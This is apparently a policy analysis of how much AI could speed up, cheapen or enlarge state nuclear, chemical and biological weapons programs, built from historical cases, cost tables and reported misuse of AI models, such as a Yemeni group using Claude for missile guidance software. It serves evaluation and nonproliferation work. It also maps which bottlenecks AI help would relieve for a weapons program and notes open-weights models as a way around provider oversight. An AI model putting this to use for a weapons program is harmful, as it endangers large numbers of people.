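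How much time AI could save depends on what the research consists of. AI might shorten reading, planning and data analysis, but a program would still have to wait for experiments, since analysis alone cannot confirm that an agent will stay potent. If a month of analysis shrinks to a week and the next trial still takes three months, the cycle falls from four months to a little over three.

For a program that would fail without AI, how much AI raises its chance of success within, say, ten years is a better measure than how much time AI saves. Many past biological programs never produced an effective weapon, so it makes little sense to ask how many months AI would have saved them.

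Chemical programs probably lie between nuclear and biological ones. A government that wanted a known type of agent might need little new research, so AI could save little time there. A large arsenal would require so much agent that building and operating production plants would probably determine how long the program took. As in the nuclear example, AI would help most with engineering work that holds up construction or production. A state that wanted only a small quantity would spend less time on production, so research could matter more.

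Outsiders may also struggle to establish whether a program exists. In November 2026, President Trump said that Iran was "looking at gases, looking at bio". He gave no evidence, according to CBS News, and Iran's foreign ministry compared the claim to the accusations that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Governments could at least argue about the timeline of Iran's nuclear program using known plants and a stockpile that inspectors had once measured.

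### Has AI shortened a real program?

Experts expect AI to speed up some weapons research, but their expectations don't show that any program has finished early. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable, which the Federation of American Scientists summarized in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), thought AI might automate parts of nuclear weapons research, especially in areas with a lot of accumulated data, such as simulating explosions and studying how weapons age. Such automation would mostly benefit countries that already have nuclear weapons, since a new program would have no aging warheads to study and little data of its own.

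Allison and Herzog go further and warn that, in the worst case, advanced AI systems might rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. Even if they are right, replacing the design team in the invented program could save anything from nothing to many months. Their model compares the ability to hide a program with the ability to detect it, using index numbers they chose for illustration, and is not meant to predict how long a program would take.

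Allison and Herzog also discuss a reason for doubt, the political scientist Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programs, as many did with earlier kinds of equipment. They reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states probably have people who can already use it. That is a fair point about skills, but a secret program would still have to decide which systems to trust, give them sensitive data and change how its staff worked.

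Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that how fast militaries can absorb AI matters more for nuclear risk than how fast the technology improves, and that absorption is slow. Weapons laboratories may adopt research tools faster than armies do, so the argument applies less directly to them. It still suggests that a model's test results at release are a poor guide to how much time a weapons program would save that year.

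Outsiders would struggle to prove how much time AI saved a real program, because they would need to know its timeline both with and without AI. Even one timeline is hard to establish. Analysts with access to secret intelligence could not agree on Iran's, although they had watched its program for decades.

### What to measure, and whether a few months matter

A useful measure is the number of months that AI saves on the critical path of a specific program, compared with a specific baseline. The program can be a real country's or a detailed hypothetical one. Its description has to say whether it already has plants or material, which other tools its staff could use, and whether its goal is a breakout quantity, a device or an arsenal. The analyst then calculates the finishing date with and without the AI system and reports the difference and its uncertainty.

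Some people will object that saving six months matters little to a program that lasts for years, especially when forecasts of such programs can be wrong by more than a decade. According to the Arms Control Association, US intelligence agencies predicted in 1999 that the United States would probably face an Iranian intercontinental missile by 2015. In 2025 Iran still had none, and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Iran might need until 2035 or longer to build a force of up to 60.

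But an error in the estimated total time does not necessarily change the estimate of how much time AI saves. If an analyst has underestimated construction by two years, the finishing dates with and without AI both move by two years, and the six months saved on engineering analysis may stay the same. Errors that change the critical path are more serious. If the design turns out to take longer than the plant, saving six months on the plant does not bring the finishing date forward.

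Governments have also used military force to achieve delays of this size. After the June 2025 strikes, the US estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon rose from 3–6 months to about 9–12 months. The attackers had other aims, and many of them hoped for a longer delay. Still, an AI system that saved Iran six months on its critical path would have cancelled the entire delay that US intelligence agencies thought the strikes had achieved.

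How much the saved months matter also depends on when the program saves them. Suppose other governments notice the invented 60-month program when production starts, at month 36. They then have 24 months before the weapon is ready, and they need 20 to respond. If AI saves 6 months of engineering analysis before production starts, the governments notice the program at month 30 and the weapon is ready at month 54, so they still have 24 months. If AI instead saves 6 months after production starts, they have only 18, and their response comes 2 months too late.

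## Can AI stand in for scarce scientists and engineers?

AI saves a weapons program time mainly by doing work that its staff would otherwise do. A government can usually hire graduates for that work. It has more trouble finding people who have made such a weapon before, because there are few of them, and much of what they know is unwritten.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will to have one. The list includes fissile material, processing plants, a test site and money, as well as physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. AI might do some of the specialists' work, but it is harder to see how it could replace the institutions.

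Specialists also bring tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that such knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that started again would be partly reinventing the bomb, even with all the documents.

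In a summary of their article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the Manhattan Project's physicists had underestimated.

An experiment from the 1960s seems to point the other way. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory in California picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but a paper design leaves out much of the engineering done at Los Alamos. The experiment is stronger evidence against expecting large uplift from an AI system that can design a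 bomb on paper, because a state's experts hardly need help with something three newcomers did without AI.

How much tacit knowledge AI could replace depends on why the knowledge is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some of it, such as the reason a designer chose one material over another, is unwritten only because nobody took the trouble to record it. An AI system might work out that reason from published research, or from transcripts of interviews with the program's older engineers. But a technician who can hear that a machine is about to fail has a skill that no transcript fully conveys. AI could explain what to listen for, but a new technician would still need months beside the machine.

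### Teams, managers and secrecy

Having the right people isn't enough if they work badly together. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that the intangible factors that hold back biological weapons programs constrain small programs, such as South Africa's, in the same way as large ones. Her 2015 book of the same title focuses on expertise and organization. It describes biological weapons development as difficult, slow and expensive, and concludes that programs rarely get the results they expect, however much they invest. Four scholars who reviewed the book for ISSF, an international security forum, agreed that it significantly broadened research on the spread of weapons.

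If she is right, a government can't simply pay to remove these obstacles, and AI would have to do something that money doesn't.

Secrecy creates another problem for weapons programs because it restricts how knowledge spreads. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recounts that the Soviet organization Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. People who don't know what a project is for cannot easily tell which of their findings another team needs.

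Unlike an extra scientist, an AI system that had read every team's reports could pass on what one team had learned to another that was stuck on the same problem. But the program's managers would have to give the system access to files that are kept separate for secrecy, and a single leak could then expose everything. If they instead gave each team its own system with access only to that team's files, the teams would stay separated and most of the problem would remain.

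### Libya had the equipment

Libya bought nuclear technology that it never managed to use. It bought from the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani who had stolen European plans for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The network also supplied Iran and North Korea. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, quotes Khan as saying that his Iranian and Libyan customers "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". When the network collapsed after a shipment to Libya was intercepted in 2003, Libya still had no real enrichment program.

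A shortage of skilled people was only one reason Libya's nuclear program failed. Montgomery writes that Khan's customers received incomplete plans and some parts that were used or broken, that Libya was slow to start making parts itself, and that its program was badly governed. The Libyan government may also have wanted a bargaining chip as much as a weapon. An AI system might have noticed that the plans were incomplete, but it could not have repaired the parts or made the government more determined.

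North Korea did much better with help from the same network. It chose a better design than Libya or Iran did, and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. The comparison suggests that the buyer's own abilities mattered a great deal. However, Khan's network did not materially speed up North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium.

Outside help can even slow a program down. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design after switching to Khan's plans, while countries that developed their own simpler machines took two years on average. Pakistan had other problems, including rivalry within its program and little oversight of Khan, so the stolen plans may not explain the whole four-year difference. Still, an evaluator should allow for negative uplift. An AI system that confidently recommended an approach beyond a program's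 abilities could delay it by years, and a test that only counted correct answers would not measure that harm.

### What Iran lost when Israel killed its scientists

Libya had equipment but too few people who could use it. When Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it also targeted and killed Iranian nuclear scientists.

The evidence on what the killings achieved is limited. Albright's view that they made a working Iranian bomb much less certain is one expert's judgment. The strikes added six months to the official US estimate, but that increase reflects the bombing as well as the deaths, and it measures time rather than the chance that the weapon would work.

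If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, the number of scientists killed is probably a poor measure of what Iran lost. A few deaths could have done lasting damage if the scientists had kept the difficult work to themselves, but Iran might have recovered quickly if they had trained younger colleagues. Outsiders rarely know enough about a secret program to tell which was the case.

AI could partly offset such a loss. Iran could give a model the dead scientists' reports and test records, and the model might help their successors understand the scientists' decisions. But it would recover little that the scientists had not recorded, and staff in a secret program have good reasons to keep few records.

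### Would a program know how to use the help?

Allison and Herzog argue that AI "may soon substitute machine-generated expertise" for the skilled people who design and conceal a nuclear weapon. They also expect it to make tacit knowledge less of a barrier by guiding less experienced staff. Companies already want their models to be good at mathematics, programming and science so that they can sell them to as many customers as possible. These abilities are also useful in weapons work, so nobody has to build an AI system specifically for it.

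They don't claim that this has already happened. They describe the models' expertise as often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's, and they think complex, high-stakes work still needs human review. Their simulation shows how much more dangerous the world would be if AI replaced expertise, but it can't show whether AI can do so, because the speed at which AI helps weapons programs is one of its inputs. In the slowest scenario, models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. In the fastest, the technologies that help a program double in capability every seven months.

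Montgomery is skeptical of new technologies in general. He divides their spread into four stages. A program first gains access to a technology (diffusion), then puts it into regular use (adoption), then changes its existing systems to fit it (integration). Meanwhile, other governments respond and may cancel the benefit (stabilization). Khan's customers gained access but struggled with adoption and integration.

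He also points out that governments built around one ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they are badly run. Governments that look for outside help are often the least able to use it. If the same holds for AI, the governments that most need a substitute for experts will benefit least from it.

Montgomery makes this argument about AI, 3D printing and remote sensing together, and most of what he writes about AI concerns detecting weapons programs. His doubts about AI as a substitute for staff therefore rest largely on how earlier technologies fared. Allison and Herzog reply that most states already have people who can use AI, and they point to Ukraine, where drone-racing enthusiasts became the core of the country's military drone operations. But the racers already had the skill the army needed, while an office worker who is good with a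 chatbot does not know how to run an enrichment plant.

AI seems easier to adopt than a centrifuge. Imported machinery depends on materials and suppliers that the buyer may not have, while the user of an AI system can describe the equipment on hand and ask for advice that suits it. But good advice requires an accurate description. Staff in a badly run program may hide failures from their superiors, and the AI system's advice would then be based on the same false reports that everyone else receives. Allison and Herzog are more persuasive about programs that lack particular skills, and Montgomery about programs that can't organize the skills they have.

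### A missile project in Yemen

The most direct account of AI replacing weapons engineers comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that a group in northern Yemen had used its model Claude "in place of human software engineers". The group was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of other missiles. Claude worked on the guidance software. The group ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a job, such as writing or reviewing code, as the head of a small engineering team would.

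The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the group asked Claude again for help finding out why. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

This account is Anthropic's own, and the company acknowledges that it saw only part of the program. The weapons were conventional, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working one. The failed test is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code, because rockets designed entirely by people also fail, and the fault could have been in the hardware.

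It is also unclear what the group would have done without Claude. Claude may have mainly saved it money and time if it could have hired programmers, or made the project possible if it could not. Anthropic says the group already had the hardware and the expertise to work with it, so Claude filled a gap in an existing team. That gap was in software, where an engineer can run a simulation and see the result the same day. Much of the work in a nuclear or biological program takes longer to produce results.

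Anthropic's evidence about scientists is more mixed. One virus researcher, whose work could have had military as well as medical uses, exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the benefit was limited and mostly clerical. Another person used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Anthropic does not assert that either researcher intended harm, and a draft application doesn't show that the experiments would work. But a judgment about how much of a scientist's job AI can do may be out of date as soon as a better model appears.

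### A simulated test of drone software

Anthropic ran a more controlled test of weapons engineering, described in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Five models each had to write software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle. After every launch, the model saw what had happened and could revise its code. Each model had five trials of twelve launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches per model. The settings differed in how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what surrounded it.

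| Model | Hits in all nine settings | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 20% | 80% | 47% |
| Mythos Preview | 13% | 70% | 20% |
| Mythos 5 | 10% | 53% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6% | 15% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 5% | 0% |

The overall figures combine very uneven results across settings. Each setting had 60 launches, so about 48 of Opus 5's roughly 108 hits came from the easiest one. When the vehicle was hard to tell from its background, only Opus 5 ever hit it, on 8 percent of launches. None of the models could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it.

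The scores include the launches that a model used to find its mistakes. A model that missed six times, fixed its code and then hit six times would score 50 percent, even though its finished software had not missed. Anthropic considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do, because they had a fixed number of launches and no internet access or human partner. But the tests were all simulated, with simpler images than a real camera would produce, and Anthropic acknowledges that nothing substitutes for testing real hardware.

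To estimate how much of an engineer's work a model replaced, we would also need to know how well human engineers do on the same task with the same number of launches. Anthropic did not measure uplift directly. Its test is better for ranking models than for comparing them with a person.

Kimi K3's low score may matter more to a secret program than Opus 5's high one, because Kimi K3 is an open-weights model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A government that did not want a foreign company to see its weapons work would probably prefer such a model. One China-based user whom Anthropic banned was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic expects open-weights models to close the gap eventually.

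### Counting the specialists that AI replaces

The number of specialist-years that AI replaces in each role, at equal quality, is a more useful measure than a test score. A specialist-year is the work one qualified person does in a year. The evaluator estimates how much of each role's work the AI system can take over, then subtracts the time staff spend checking and correcting its output.

The table shows this for an invented program. All the figures except those in the last column are specialist-years.

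| Role | Work needed | Taken over by AI | Checking by staff | Net replaced | Needs hands or long practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and simulation | 50 | 36 | 6 | 30 | No |
| Data analysis and reports | 40 | 24 | 4 | 20 | No |
| Plant engineering | 60 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Technical work in laboratories and plants | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Management | 20 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Total | 270 | 73 | 15 | 58 | 180 of 270 |

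The AI system replaces 58 of the program's 270 specialist-years, or about 21 percent. Roles that require hands-on work or long practice account for two-thirds of the total (180 specialist-years), and the system replaces only 8 of those.

The total can be misleading because some roles are much easier to fill than others. Most governments can find programmers, so the 30 specialist-years of software work might save this program little more than salaries. If the program could not find enough experienced plant engineers, the 6 specialist-years in that row could be worth more than all the rest. An evaluator should report how hard each role is to fill as well as how much work the AI replaces. For a threshold based on replacing rare specialists, such as Anthropic's, the figure for the scarcest role matters more than the total.

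Equal quality is the hardest part to establish. Reviewers could compare work by AI and by specialists without knowing which was which, and trials with human participants could show how much checking the AI's work needs. For some tasks, though, the only convincing test is whether the product works. A critical component slightly worse than a specialist's may be useless, even though ten slightly worse reports may still be useful.

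The entries in the last column are also judgments, and Allison and Herzog would probably dispute some of them. An evaluator could test them by giving an AI system to competent people who are new to a role and comparing their results with an experienced specialist's. If the results were close in plant engineering, for example, that role would no longer count as needing long practice, and the work in roles that do would fall from 180 of the 270 specialist-years to 120.

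## Does it matter if a program becomes cheaper or produces more?

Replacing specialists may save their salaries, but those salaries can be a small part of a weapons program's spending. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, research and design took about 9 percent of the money. Most of the rest went to plants for making fissile material.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

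The project cost $1.89 billion through 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Brookings lists the spending by site, and this table groups the sites by purpose.

| Purpose | Millions of dollars at the time | Billions of 1996 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants for fissile material, with their utilities and backup plants | 1,578 | 18.0 | 84% |
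| Raw materials | 103 | 1.2 | 5% |
| Research and weapon design | 171 | 1.9 | 9% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 0.4 | 2% |

The research row combines Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, with a smaller laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a general research budget. Los Alamos alone accounted for 4 percent.

Most of the workers were at the plants too. The historian Wellerstein (2013) reports in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. He puts the number at Los Alamos and related sites at a couple of thousand at most. MacKenzie and Spinardi's higher figure of several thousand would still be only a few percent of the total. Wellerstein estimates that the project hired about 485,000 people during the war because so many quit or lost their jobs. AI could do little to replace construction workers, whose turnover at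 Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, averaged 20 percent a month.

If AI had halved the project's research costs, the project would have saved about $85 million, or 4.5 percent of its total cost. Cutting the cost of the plants by 6 percent would have saved more.

This estimate could be too high, because AI could not have halved what Los Alamos spent on "plant". *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that half of Los Alamos's spending was on plant, which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs.

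It could also be too low, because research affects what a program has to build. The Manhattan Project spent $27 million on plants for a backup material that it hardly used during the war. If research had shown earlier that the backup was unnecessary, the project would have saved that money as well as some researchers' time. The cost of the plants also includes engineering work, some of which AI might have helped with.

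The same arithmetic applies to any program. Suppose a program costs $1 billion and spends 15 percent of it on research and the rest on plants and materials. If AI halves the cost of research, the program saves $75 million, or 7.5 percent of the total. Even free research would save only 15 percent. But if AI cut the cost of plants and materials by a tenth, the program would save $85 million, more than it would from halving the cost of research.

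### South Africa built six weapons for far less

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s and then dismantled them. Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation and oversaw the dismantling, put the total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years. That was about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, roughly a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project cost. The comparison is rough because Stumpf converted many years of spending at a single year's exchange rate. He was also a government official describing his own country's program.

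Figures from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, apparently cover only Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons. In the early 1980s Armscor's program had about 100 staff and an annual budget of about 10 million rand. Only 40 of the staff worked directly on the weapons, and the other 60 worked in administration and security. By 1989 the program had 300 staff and cost 20 to 25 million rand a year to run.

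Ten years at the highest of those rates would have cost 250 million rand. A new complex and improvements to the old building cost another 36 million, bringing the total to 286 million, or 42 percent of Stumpf's upper limit. The rest presumably went mainly to enriching uranium, although Stumpf gives no breakdown. AI could have helped with some of Armscor's design and paperwork, but many of Armscor's costs were for manufacturing, buildings and guards.

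### Biological programs are cheaper, so there is less to save

Governments hide the budgets of biological weapons programs, so headcount is often the best guide to a program's size. The Soviet program had tens of thousands of people, while most others had fewer than 100.

Research and technical skill probably account for a larger share of the cost of a biological program than of a nuclear one. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post mainly about non-state groups, argues generally that AI will reduce costs most where expertise is the main expense. Even if expertise were free, a nuclear program would still have to pay for enrichment and heavy industry, whereas a biological program's equipment costs much less.

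The argument holds for percentage savings, but a government may care more about the amount of money saved. OTA estimated that the agent for a large biological arsenal would cost under $10 million, so halving that cost would save less than $5 million, which would hardly influence a government's decision. AI may therefore bring the largest percentage savings to the programs that governments can already afford most easily. A program as large as the Soviet one would be an exception, because its payroll alone must have been a large expense.

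### Would a lower price change what governments do?

Researchers who study the spread of weapons distinguish between supply (what a state can get) and demand (how much its leaders want the weapons). If demand matters most, cost is a poor measure of uplift, because a determined government will pay whatever a program costs, and lowering the cost won't persuade an uninterested one to start.

Good evidence supports this view. Iraq spent many billions of dollars on nuclear weapons and never got one, while South Africa built six for a small fraction of that. Stumpf concluded from the comparison that the huge cost of Iraq's program should not reassure anyone that money will stop other countries. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment makes a similar point about knowledge in an essay published by the Federation of American Scientists. Even before the first nuclear test, the Manhattan Project's scientists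 understood that no essential secret would keep a determined state from building a bomb.

Cost alone doesn't determine which weapons a government keeps. Cross and Carus point out that France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones, which cost far more. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons after Cuban troops began to leave Angola and the Cold War ended, even though the weapons took up only a tiny fraction of its defense budget. Stumpf considers such a reversal a political decision rather than a technical or military one.

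But these cases are a biased sample. A government that decided against a program because of its likely cost may have left no public record. Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, and 14 of them never launched a program. Cost may have put off some of them, though others may have had allies to protect them or no strong reason to continue.

Cost also influenced South Africa's decisions after its weapons program had started. In 1969 it abandoned a reactor project that was taking resources away from uranium enrichment. In 1985 its government limited the arsenal to seven weapons, and an official told the Institute for Science and International Security that President P.W. Botha had recognized how much costs could rise. A test facility for more advanced weapons would have cost about 12 million rand, which an Armscor official called considerable and perhaps prohibitive.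 South Africa was determined to have nuclear weapons, but cost still affected how many it planned and what kind.

The United States, by contrast, could afford to try several methods at once. By 1945 it had three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, and the plutonium works at Hanford. A program that can pay for only one method risks losing years if that method fails, so savings from AI could be valuable if they paid for a second one.

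Savings can also help a program survive sanctions. Suppose a program costs $100 million a year, $15 million for research and $85 million for plants and materials, and its government can spend at most $110 million. If sanctions make plants and materials 20 percent more expensive, the program will cost $117 million, and it will have to save at least $7 million a year to stay within the limit.

- Without AI, the program now costs $117 million a year. The government has to slow it down or cut part of it.
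- If AI halves the cost of research, the program costs $109.5 million and can continue as planned.

The $7.5 million annual saving changes the outcome here only because the program was so close to its spending limit. A government that could spend $120 million would have continued without AI, and one that could spend only $105 million would have had to cut back even with AI.

Cost is therefore worth including as a dimension of uplift, mainly for nuclear programs in countries with little money to spare. Even in those programs, the most important savings would come from plants and materials. A lower price would rarely change a government's decision about a small biological program.

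### What higher output means

A program can increase its output by making more weapons, keeping a larger stock of material, or trying more designs. AI could affect each of these very differently.

South Africa completed less than one nuclear weapon a year on average, a pace that Stumpf says matched the enrichment plant's production schedule. Faster design work would not have produced more weapons, because there was no spare uranium for them. A more reliable plant might have increased production, since an accident stopped the plant in August 1979 and it did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. The plant also made fuel for civilian reactors, so the government could have increased weapons production simply by making less fuel.

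Higher output is useful only if the government wants it. South Africa's strategy was to keep its weapons secret at first. If a serious threat arose, it would privately tell powers such as the United States about them, and if they didn't help, it would announce the weapons or test one. A handful of weapons was enough for this. An AI system that doubled the plant's output might have let South Africa finish its seventh weapon sooner, but the arsenal would not have grown unless the government raised its limit.

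AI could increase the number of designs a program tries more easily than its other kinds of output, because much of the work is done on computers. But a program that can test only five designs a year will still test five if AI lets its staff propose a hundred instead of ten, so it benefits only if the larger pool lets it choose five better ones. An evaluator should therefore count the designs that pass a test, because the number proposed is a poor measure of what the program has gained.

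### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet biological weapons program, which included Biopreparat, was unusual for its capability as well as its size and length. Cross and Carus write that it is believed to have developed effective munitions, and that only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the ability to spread biological agents on a large scale.

Even so, it is hard to say how much the Soviet program produced. Countries rarely keep stockpiles of biological weapons, and large programs have tended to rely on facilities that would make and fill weapons when needed. The measure that matters is therefore how much a program could produce after receiving an order, and counting finished weapons would miss most of that capacity. Cross and Carus call it impossible to quantify a biological program's real capabilities. Someone with full access to the facilities might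 be able to do it, but few outsiders ever have such access.

The Soviet program was hard to detect or understand despite its size. Cross and Carus recall that a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called the failure to assess it correctly the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Scholars know so little about how the Soviet military planned to use the weapons that they question whether it had a doctrine for using them in battle.

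Higher output would have been of little value to most other biological programs. After the Second World War, most of them belonged to intelligence and security services that wanted to assassinate individuals, which takes very little material. A military chemical arsenal, by contrast, requires hundreds of tons of agent, so high output matters from the start.

### The first weapon and the hundredth

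When a country has no nuclear weapons, other governments can try to keep it that way through inspections, sanctions, negotiations or force. Once it has ten, they have to deter it from using them. If it goes from ten to a hundred, it can threaten more targets and is more likely to have weapons left after an attack. Its rivals may then build more of their own. Arms control can still help limit the arsenal.

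The average cost of a weapon also differs from the cost of producing one more. According to Wellerstein, 73 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending was on plant rather than operations. Brookings divides the project's cost up to August 1945 by the four bombs produced and gets an average of $5 billion each in 1996 prices. But a fifth bomb would not have cost another $5 billion, because the plants had already been built.

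Suppose a program spends $900 million before it can make any weapons, with $150 million going to research and $750 million to plants. Each weapon then costs another $10 million, and the plants can eventually supply a hundred weapons. The table shows what two kinds of AI help would save, in millions of dollars.

| | Cost of the first weapon | Cost of going from 10 weapons to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 910 | 900 |
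| AI halves the cost of research | 835 | 900 |
| AI makes each weapon a fifth cheaper to produce | 908 | 720 |

Cheaper research lowers the cost of the first weapon by 8 percent but doesn't change the cost of the later expansion. Cheaper production hardly changes the cost of the first weapon but lowers the cost of the expansion by 20 percent. An evaluator who asked only whether AI helps a state get its first weapon would miss almost all of the savings from cheaper production. This matters because a state that already has an arsenal, with working plants and years of operating data, may be best placed to use AI in production.

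### How to measure cost and output

To measure savings, an analyst should compare how much money a program needs to reach a fixed result by a fixed date with and without the AI system. The result could be one nuclear weapon or a plant with a certain capacity. The date matters because a program can often save money by taking longer. The analyst should also state the price year, list what the program already owns, and include the cost of the AI system and the computers that run it.

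The measure of output is how much a program produces in a year with a fixed budget and fixed plants. Without those limits, an analyst might credit AI with an increase that came from a new building. For a program that keeps no stockpile, the analyst can instead use how much it could produce in a set period after an order.

A program can use a productivity gain to cut costs or to produce more, but it cannot get the full benefit of both. If it makes 10 units a year for $100 million and AI makes it 25 percent more productive, it can make 12.5 units for the same money or 10 units for $80 million.

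Civilian industry is a better place than past weapons programs to look for AI's effect on cost or output, because drug makers, chemical companies and nuclear fuel plants have comparable equipment and keep detailed accounts. A useful study would compare a plant's cost per unit or yearly output before and after the company introduced AI, and ideally include similar plants that did not introduce it.

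Much of what companies report about AI and laboratory automation measures intermediate work, such as experiments run or reports written, rather than cost or finished output. A laboratory whose robots run twice as many experiments has not necessarily developed twice as many products, and a factory whose engineers finish their reports sooner may ship no more than before. A real gain in a civilian plant might also be smaller in a weapons program, which may have to keep its data away from outside suppliers and run its plants with less experienced staff.

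## How far do materials, plants and tests limit what AI can add?

Engineers who finish their calculations early may still wait years for a plant. Every weapons program has such bottlenecks, but they constrain work on some weapons much more than on others.

### The bottlenecks for each kind of weapon

Nuclear programs face the tightest limit. In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda notes that only two isotopes (variants of an element) are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and one of them does not occur naturally. A state has to make its material in plants that take years to build, and it cannot switch to a more common material.

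A chemical program needs precursors, the chemicals that react to form an agent. Governments control trade in some of them, and Bajema and Zarka think large quantities are still hard to acquire. The program also needs production equipment and people who can handle toxic substances safely. But a country with a chemical industry may already have some of these.

Organisms multiply, so a biological program does not need a steady supply of a scarce ingredient. Its difficulties come later, in growing the organisms reliably, keeping them stable and testing the product on animals or outdoors. Bajema and Zarka judge that AI does not solve the problem of keeping an agent alive and effective. Little data exists for this stage because it has few civilian uses.

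These physical limits are weakest for biological weapons, because research makes up more of the work and most of the equipment is ordinary. Problems with growth, stability or testing can still stall a program.

### A limit on the speed-up

A simple formula gives the most that faster analysis can achieve. Let p be the share of the critical path that AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. If the whole program takes one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p, and the rest shrinks to p/s. The program as a whole becomes faster by a factor of:

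1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much time extra processors save when only part of a calculation can run in parallel.

In the invented 60-month program, engineering analysis for the plant takes 12 months on the critical path. Suppose that analysis during final assembly and testing takes another 3. Thinking work then takes 15 of the 60 months, so p is 0.25. Construction, production and physical tests take the other 45 months.

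- If AI makes the thinking work three times as fast, it takes 5 months instead of 15. The program takes 50 months, which is 1.2 times faster.
- If AI makes it ten times as fast, the program takes 46.5 months.
- If the thinking work takes no time at all, the program takes 45 months, which is 1.33 times faster.

A model that triples the speed of analysis therefore saves 10 of the 15 months that analysis takes, and later models could save at most another 5 by speeding it up further. If AI could also triple the speed of 15 months of physical work, it would save another 10 months, and the program would take 40 months.

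A hypothetical biological program lasts 30 months, half of them spent on analysis. Tripling the speed of analysis would shorten it to 20 months, and unlimited speed would shorten it to 15. The same AI system makes this program 1.5 times as fast, but the nuclear one only 1.2 times as fast.

### When AI can beat the formula

The formula assumes that AI changes how long tasks take but not which tasks the program does. A program that chooses a better route can avoid some physical work. If AI helped the 60-month program find a simpler plant that took 9 fewer months to build, the program would finish in 51 months even if its analysis went no faster. A bad choice of route can also add years, as Pakistan's switch to stolen centrifuge plans may have done.

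AI could also reduce the number of failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the program needs 1/q attempts on average, so raising the chance of success from one in four to one in two cuts the average from four attempts to two. Suppose 12 of the program's 45 physical months consist of four three-month attempts to get the plant running properly. Better advice that halved the number of attempts would save 6 months. If AI also tripled the speed of analysis, the program would take 44 months, one month less than with instant analysis and the usual number of failures.

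An analyst could make the formula cover the avoidable failures by counting them as part of p. But their share can't be worked out from a project schedule, because it depends on how good the AI system's advice is. The formula is therefore useful for checking claims about faster analysis, but it is a poor way to estimate the value of better decisions.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

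Automated laboratories could weaken the limit more directly, by speeding up experiments. A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that uses each round of results to choose the next experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how researchers have used such laboratories to make inorganic materials and to design, build and test proteins.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to lower the cost of making a harmless protein without using living cells. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months with minimal human intervention. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' paper, reports that the cost per gram fell 40 percent below the best earlier result and that the yield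 per liter rose 27 percent.

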